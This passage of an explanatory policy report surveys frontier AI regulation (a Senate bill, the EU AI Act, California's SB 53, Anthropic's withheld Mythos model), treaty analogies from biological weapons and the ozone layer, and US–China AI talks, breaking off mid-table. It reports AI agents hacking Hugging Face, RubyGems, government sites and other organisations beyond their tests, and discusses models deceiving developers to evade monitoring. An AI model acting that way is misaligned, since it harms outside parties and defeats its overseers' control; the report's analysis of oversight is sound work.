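Only Congress can give federal safety rules a firmer basis than a president's order. In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) describes the draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on a Reuters report that relied mainly on congressional aides. The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

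This would go much further than the accord, because officials could stop a release even if the company's own committee had approved it. But the power to stop releases would not have prevented the intrusions by OpenAI's agents, which happened during the company's training and testing. The government would also need experts who could judge a new model quickly and defend their judgement in court against a company that knew the model far better.

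The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. If the companies ran the tests themselves, officials would approve or block models based on the companies' own evidence. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

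In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced another bill, which would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems before release. The text of the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft was still unpublished in mid-September 2026. Both proposals have little time left, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

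The White House proposed a law that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. The law was still a proposal in July. The Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would create a federal duty of care in exchange.

Trump and his allies had already tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the states kept their powers unless judges or Congress took them away.

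There is a good argument for a single national standard. An AI model sold in one state is available in all of them, and 50 sets of rules could cost companies a great deal without making anyone safer. But the effect of preemption depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress replaced them with a strong duty of care, frontier developers would face stricter rules everywhere. If it left safety to the accord, it would replace binding requirements, including California's, with promises that companies could break without penalty.

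## Binding laws in Europe and California, and the Mythos model

The European Union and California both have laws that bind frontier developers and let authorities punish violations. The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI, from facial recognition to software that screens job applicants, and a short part of it covers the most capable models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on those models.

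### What Europe requires

The Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The definition that applies to the EU AI Act's *Article 55* includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety or "the society as a whole", which is broad enough to cover human extinction. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it. Engineers often estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

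training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 10^25 calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, and a developer can try to show that a larger one is not.

Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Article 55 also requires them to:

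1. test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
3. report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and the equipment it runs on against intruders.

A code of practice explains these duties in more detail. Its safety chapter focuses on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Developers can follow the code to show they comply with the Act, or convince the Commission in some other way. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* reports that more than twenty companies signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

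Neither the Act nor the code sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a legal commentary from April 2026, called this the most critical weakness, because a company must reduce risk but largely decides for itself when it has done enough.

A developer can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, 3% is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, though a recall would do little about an open-weight model.

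The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries. The Commission can still investigate a model that a company also sells to civilians, but not an autonomous weapon that an army builds with it. The Act would not stop a European army or intelligence service from using AI in the two ways that Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

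The EU has also postponed other parts of the law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and the safety of power and water supplies. The rules for most of these will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The delay does not change the rules for frontier models, but it has some bearing on extinction risk because RAND's researchers thought an AI would need control of physical systems to kill everyone.

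### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for frontier models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It spent that year in private talks with developers, and such talks are still its preferred first step. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release.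 More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

The Commission's language soon became tougher. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order", and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the report, the office acted because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient.

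The enforcement reported so far consists of questions, which is a reasonable start for a new regulator. A bigger worry is that the AI Office may have too few people to judge the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

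### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Critics feared that the shutdown rule would discourage companies from releasing open models.

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law's main requirements are that developers publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers face the strictest requirements.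 The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

These assessments cover models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders can rarely examine. But California's *SB 53* requires only summaries of the assessments and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law, so independent scientists cannot check the assessments.

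SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. A researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, might not qualify.

California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which was previously voluntary. But developers write the frameworks themselves and can change them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.002% of annual sales for a company with sales of $50 billion a year. Nobody in California can use the law to stop a release, and Congress could still override it.

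### When a company has to report an accident

The attack on Hugging Face tested both laws. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required this but may not cover future incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test.

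The European Commission's guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives some support to a strict reading. It states that companies can use some models internally without triggering the rules, but not models with systemic risk. That passage concerns models a company has built into a working system, so lawyers can still argue about whether the rules cover a prototype under test.

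Companies also have to guess which incidents are "serious", because the Act does not make this clear. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered weakness. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit the weakness. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems or about the German wiki that its agents had filled with messages. OpenAI may have read the law narrowly without breaking it.

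California's wording is narrower still. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, so a company that loses control of a model may not have to report it if nobody gets hurt. The fourth has three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The model deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring.
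2. It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The incident shows that the risk of a catastrophe is materially higher.

OpenAI's agents may have met the first condition, though using every available means to solve a task is not necessarily deception. They arguably met the second, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a real attack. The third is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone, so deception should not be a condition for reporting. Even a mandatory report has to include little more than a date and a short summary. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition.

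The gap is likely to matter more as companies' private models pull ahead of their public ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted that charts Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model is markedly more capable than the company's best public model.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

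In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses unknown to the software's makers, reportedly in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected operators of critical infrastructure access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also committed $100 million to help them repair their systems before attackers obtained similar tools.

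Mythos was also a large step up in general ability. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own scores, estimated that Mythos scored about 8 points higher than a Claude model released two months earlier. At the previous rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic based the scores partly on internal tests, so they are not directly comparable with public scores. They also do not measure hacking separately.

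Just Security argued that governments had depended on Anthropic's goodwill. No regulator could have demanded the model, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing it to everyone. A less careful developer might have released it that widely, or even published its weights.

The authorities' powers differed considerably:

| Authority | What it could see | What it could demand | What it could forbid |
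|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, April 2026 | What Anthropic reported or shared in talks | Nothing it could enforce until August | Nothing until August |
| European Commission, since August 2026 | The same, plus answers to formal requests | Information, access for testing, safety measures | Sale in the EU |
| California, if training took over 10^26 calculations | Published reports and confidential summaries | That Anthropic meet its reporting duties and follow its framework | Nothing |
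| US government | Results of voluntary tests | Nothing under an AI safety law | Nothing under an AI safety law |

The American government had some knowledge of AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests them under voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic. According to the newsletter AI Central, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Several federal agencies also asked for access to Mythos, only weeks after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

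Even with its present powers, the Commission could have done little more about the release, since Anthropic had already chosen the cautious option. It could have asked for access to test the model, but it could not have ordered Anthropic to let a particular hospital or power company use Mythos to repair its systems. The Act lets the Commission restrict a model but not require wider access to it, so Anthropic would still have decided whom to protect first.

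Just Security cites reports that a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models within weeks. Article 55 already required Anthropic to protect its models, but the Commission could not yet punish a failure to do so. Under SB 53, such access would probably not count as a critical incident unless it led to injury or death.

Just Security calls for regulators to have the power to test models before release and block those that exceed a defined level of danger. This would protect the public from a reckless company, but a government that could demand Mythos could also use it to attack other countries' computers. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's limits on military use, so such an attack was plausible. It would be safer if the regulator could block a model but had no right to use it.

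### How a threshold can miss its target

Lawmakers use the amount of computing as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas abilities can't be tested until training has produced something to test. But better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a forum post, backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). SB 53 does not require developers to publish a report before release or to report incidents for models below the threshold, however capable they are.

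Anthropic did not identify the models. A reply to the forum post pointed out that Mythos could still be above the threshold, so the public cannot tell whether California's reporting rules applied to it.

Another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face case outside regulation. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports this. It also reports that he admitted Anthropic does not know how much computing its competitors use, so his explanation of the Hugging Face case is uncertain. Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests that California's definition of an incident would have been a problem anyway.

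Since June Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, although it expects the change to affect it more than most competitors. This would help for a while. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that needed 10^26 calculations at first would need only 10^25 after

ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

On that assumption, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress. Over the same period, cheaper chips would push more ordinary models above the threshold, and officials would have to spend time on them.

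OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure that could solve part of the problem. Companies would set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss is a useful research tool but leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that adds skills such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

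The EU is better placed than California to deal with this, since the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. But officials first have to discover that a small model is dangerous. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to pass them. Just Security's proposal to license large training runs has the same weakness, because a company with efficient methods could stay below the limit.

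### What the laws have achieved

The laws still have some value despite these faults. In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires it too, and New York will from January 2027. Companies had already published safety frameworks, but none had voluntarily let a public authority fine it for breaking its own.

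OpenAI's report to the AI Office is weaker evidence than it appears, because the company also announced the Hugging Face attack publicly and might have told officials anyway. The Commission's requests in the autumn are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but officials found them inadequate and had a legal right to ask for more. Transluce, which uncovered some of OpenAI's intrusions into government websites, had no such right.

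Tech Policy Press defends the Act because it created a body that can update the rules as well as enforce them. This is an advantage over an American executive order, which the next president can cancel in a day. It also answers some of the criticism that the Act is vague, because a detailed list of safety measures written in 2024 would already be out of date. But the Commission has to make the rules more precise as it learns, or companies will keep deciding what the rules mean.

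It also depends on people outside government to learn what is happening. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to need outside auditors as well, because they have too few experts of their own. An auditor or employee can alert officials to something a company left out of its reports, and officials can then require the company to explain it.

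## Two earlier treaties, on biological weapons and on the ozone layer

No country can deal alone with a danger that crosses borders, so governments sign treaties. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Two other treaties had very different results. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, while the Montreal Protocol ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

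### A ban without inspectors

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work on germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. A factory that can grow bacteria for a vaccine can often grow them for a weapon, so whether it breaches the treaty may depend on what its owner intends.

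The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, over a debunked claim about weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. At about the same time, Soviet leaders chose to pursue such weapons and wanted to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more effective than natural ones, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that hid much of this work. At its peak, the whole programme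 employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. Biopreparat's staff divided their time about equally between new weapons and cures, so even an inspector inside would have seen a lot of legitimate medical work.

Scientists helped create the programme. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Zilinskas writes that researchers "play[ed] the military card" to get genetic engineering into the country. The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria show that experts can restrain dangerous research, but these Soviet biologists promoted it because it brought their field funding.

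### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials blamed contaminated meat, put up posters warning about it, and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the medical records. The army did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, who might have saved more lives had they known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

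American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory. When Western newspapers reported the outbreak in 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. These signs were consistent with an accident but did not prove that one had happened.

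In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other independent scientists who heard them found it plausible but wanted more evidence. Meselson had asked to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk before 1986 and asked again that year, but he got permission only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

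His team did not have the confiscated records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where the patients had been before they fell ill. Nobody knew how residents would react to strangers asking about anthrax, but "everybody gave them tea and cake", Meselson told Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*.

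The team could locate 66 patients. Sixty of them had lived, worked or attended army training in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five patients from other parts of the city had come to the strip for army training that began on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but rarely during the rest of the month. Unlike contaminated meat, a cloud of spores from Compound 19 could explain this pattern. The team calculated that the cloud might have held less than a gram of spores, perhaps only a few milligrams.

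Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That estimate looks far too high. About 2% of the workers in one badly affected factory workshop died, and the same rate across the entire city would have meant 24,000 deaths.

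### How the truth came out

Defectors revealed that the laboratory exposed by the accident was part of a larger programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, reached the West in 1989 and described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992 and provided more details. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have again called it purely defensive, and Zilinskas reports that the Soviet government's documents about it are still secret.

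Pasechnik exposed the programme 17 years after the convention was signed, and Moscow took another three to admit it. This delay is good evidence that governments need people outside their control, but outsiders have a mixed record too. American officials were right about Sverdlovsk more than a decade before independent scientists could prove it, and some of those scientists had half believed the false story. The scientists also needed a new government's permission to investigate. An AI treaty would therefore benefit from protecting employees who report secret work, though such protection is hardest to provide in the most secretive countries.

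An opinion article in TIME cites the convention as evidence that diplomacy saves lives, and no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. But according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026), he also said that countries have no way to verify compliance and that AI is making biological weapons easier to obtain.

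Negotiators tried to add inspections to the biological weapons convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories without reliably catching cheats. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that a working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen the convention, including verification, and hopes to send recommendations to a conference in 2027.

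### How the world saved the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living cells. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this layer. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to it. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃):

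Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom free to repeat the process, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two thirds of its ozone. That loss would have harmed people, crops and wild plants, so CFCs threatened much of life on land.

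Campaigners and consumers acted before most governments. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned for a ban on CFC spray cans in 1974. Many people stopped buying them, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

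The producers resisted at first. DuPont, the largest, called the theory unproven but promised in 1975 to stop production if the evidence became convincing. It largely gave up its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in roughly a decade. DuPont resumed its search in 1986, when new rules seemed likely again. It now had a commercial reason to support a treaty, since a worldwide ban would create a market for the substitutes it was developing.

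In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Governments tightened the treaty as the science and the substitutes improved, eventually requiring rich countries to stop almost all production by 1996 and poorer countries to do so by 2010.

Two measures persuaded reluctant countries to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries cover the cost of complying, and rich countries have since put more than $4 billion into it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

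Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. Scientists who assessed the ozone layer for the United Nations in 2022 expected it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

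Governments could not have protected the ozone layer alone, because they relied on chemists to discover the danger and on companies to replace the products. But voluntary action was not enough either, since production rose after the consumer boycott.

### How scientists caught a breach

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that somebody was breaking the treaty. They had been measuring one of the main CFCs, CFC-11, which countries had reported almost no production of since 2006. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so scientists can calculate how much people are still releasing:

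annual emissions = amount that breaks down in a year − fall in the total amount in the air

The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and lost about one fiftieth of it, 100,000 tonnes, every year. If the total fell by only 35,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 65,000 tonnes that year. Old refrigerators and foam still leaked some of it, but those leaks should have been shrinking. Montzka's team found that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012.

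The measurements pointed to eastern Asia but not to any factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed some illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

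Verification has to reveal a breach early enough for others to respond, and provide evidence good enough to show who is responsible. Emissions of CFC-11 are unusually easy to detect, because the gas spreads around the world and no government can hide it. Even so, about six years passed between when emissions began to rise and the first published warning, a delay the ozone layer could tolerate.

Inspectors of biological laboratories have no such help. Suppose that one inspection has a 10% chance of exposing a hidden programme. If each visit were independent of the others, the chance that at least one of seven visits would expose it would be

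1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

But the visits would not really be independent, since a government that knew how to deceive one team could deceive the next in the same way. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as satellite images, purchase records and employee testimony, would work better than repeating one kind.

### Which treaty AI resembles

Five conditions helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. AI clearly meets only one of them at present.

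| Condition | Ozone layer | Biological weapons | Which case AI resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Measured ozone loss | Mostly hidden | The failure, for the worst harms |
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | Many capable laboratories | The success, for now |
| Cheap substitutes | Yes, once companies looked | Only other weapons | Mostly the failure |
| Measurable breaches | Yes, in the air | Very hard to detect | Mostly the failure |
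| Low military value | Yes | States disagreed | The failure |

**Visible harm.** People can see some of the harm that AI does, including the intrusions by OpenAI's agents. But scientists cannot observe the early stages of human extinction and project the rest, as they did with ozone loss. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, considers AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. This does not necessarily rule out a treaty, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had firm proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss. However, they had a well-tested chemical theory, and no comparable theory exists for how a superintelligence would behave.

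A handful of companies build the most capable models, and the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so an agreement between a few parties could cover most of the danger. However, unlike a chemical plant, an open-weight model can be copied by anyone at almost no cost. Better training methods also let smaller developers catch up, so the number of producers that matter could grow quickly.

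Nothing else does everything that general-purpose AI can do. Narrower systems could replace it for some purposes, such as designing medicines, and Cal Newport thinks companies could give up their most dangerous agents without losing much. DuPont's example suggests that companies may not look seriously for a substitute until they expect a ban. A developer with a demonstrably safer kind of AI to sell would profit from restrictions on the dangerous kind, though its competitors would call that regulatory capture.

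**Measurable breaches.** Training an AI model leaves no gas in the atmosphere, but it does require chips and electricity. A common AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. To complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

The chips would draw 40 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Satellites and electricity companies could detect a site of that size, but from outside it would look like any other data centre, much as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were calculating, and developers and armed forces would be reluctant to reveal that. If better methods cut the computing needed to a tenth, 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts would be enough, and a government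 could hide those far more easily.

**Low military value.** CFCs mattered little to armies, whereas AI already helps them analyse intelligence and attack computer networks. The landmine ban is a partial counterexample, because most countries gave up a weapon that their armies found useful. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, describes a July meeting on whether that ban and other agreements could serve as models for dealing with extreme AI risks. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and several European countries near Russia decided to leave it in 2025. Governments share an interest in avoiding AI that nobody can control, since it would be no more useful to them than to their enemies. But a similar interest didn't stop the Soviet Union from developing contagious weapons that could have infected its own people.

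### How much cheating a treaty can survive

The illegal CFC-11 slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but if MIRI is right that any superintelligent AI would kill everyone, a treaty that stopped 99% of attempts to build one could still fail completely. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary safeguards can contain capable AI, occasional cheating would matter much less, and a treaty could aim to make accidents rarer and less severe.

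The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Üzümcü's former organisation oversees, falls between the two extremes. It took effect in 1997 and requires countries to declare their chemical weapons and admit inspectors. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The convention has made the world safer despite Syria's violation, because the destroyed weapons can no longer be used.

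This supports Robinson and Üzümcü's view that governments can reduce a global risk together, but it is much weaker evidence that they could eliminate one. An AI treaty with inspectors could slow a race and reveal some secret projects. To rule out even one dangerous system, governments would need to detect breaches more reliably than they did with chemical weapons, and faster than scientists did with CFC-11.

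## Talks between the United States and China, and at the United Nations

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, discussed the technology at two summits in the autumn of 2026. They agreed to keep talking and to set up a way to contact each other about accidents, but neither promised to limit what its companies build.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

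Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

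Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a link for written messages that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion at least 29 days after recording it, and no federal AI safety law requires American companies to report such incidents to Washington. If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might find out before the White House did.

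The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump posted on the day of the summit that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he still opposed guardrails. But Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump and Xi had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi called for more contact and coordination to prevent AI risks, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language account by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree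 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", though Trump gave no details of them.

The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described another agreement in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. The second is much weaker, because a general could order an attack and let AI choose every target. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

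| Agreement | Who announced it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | The White House, in writing | Whether it has to produce anything |
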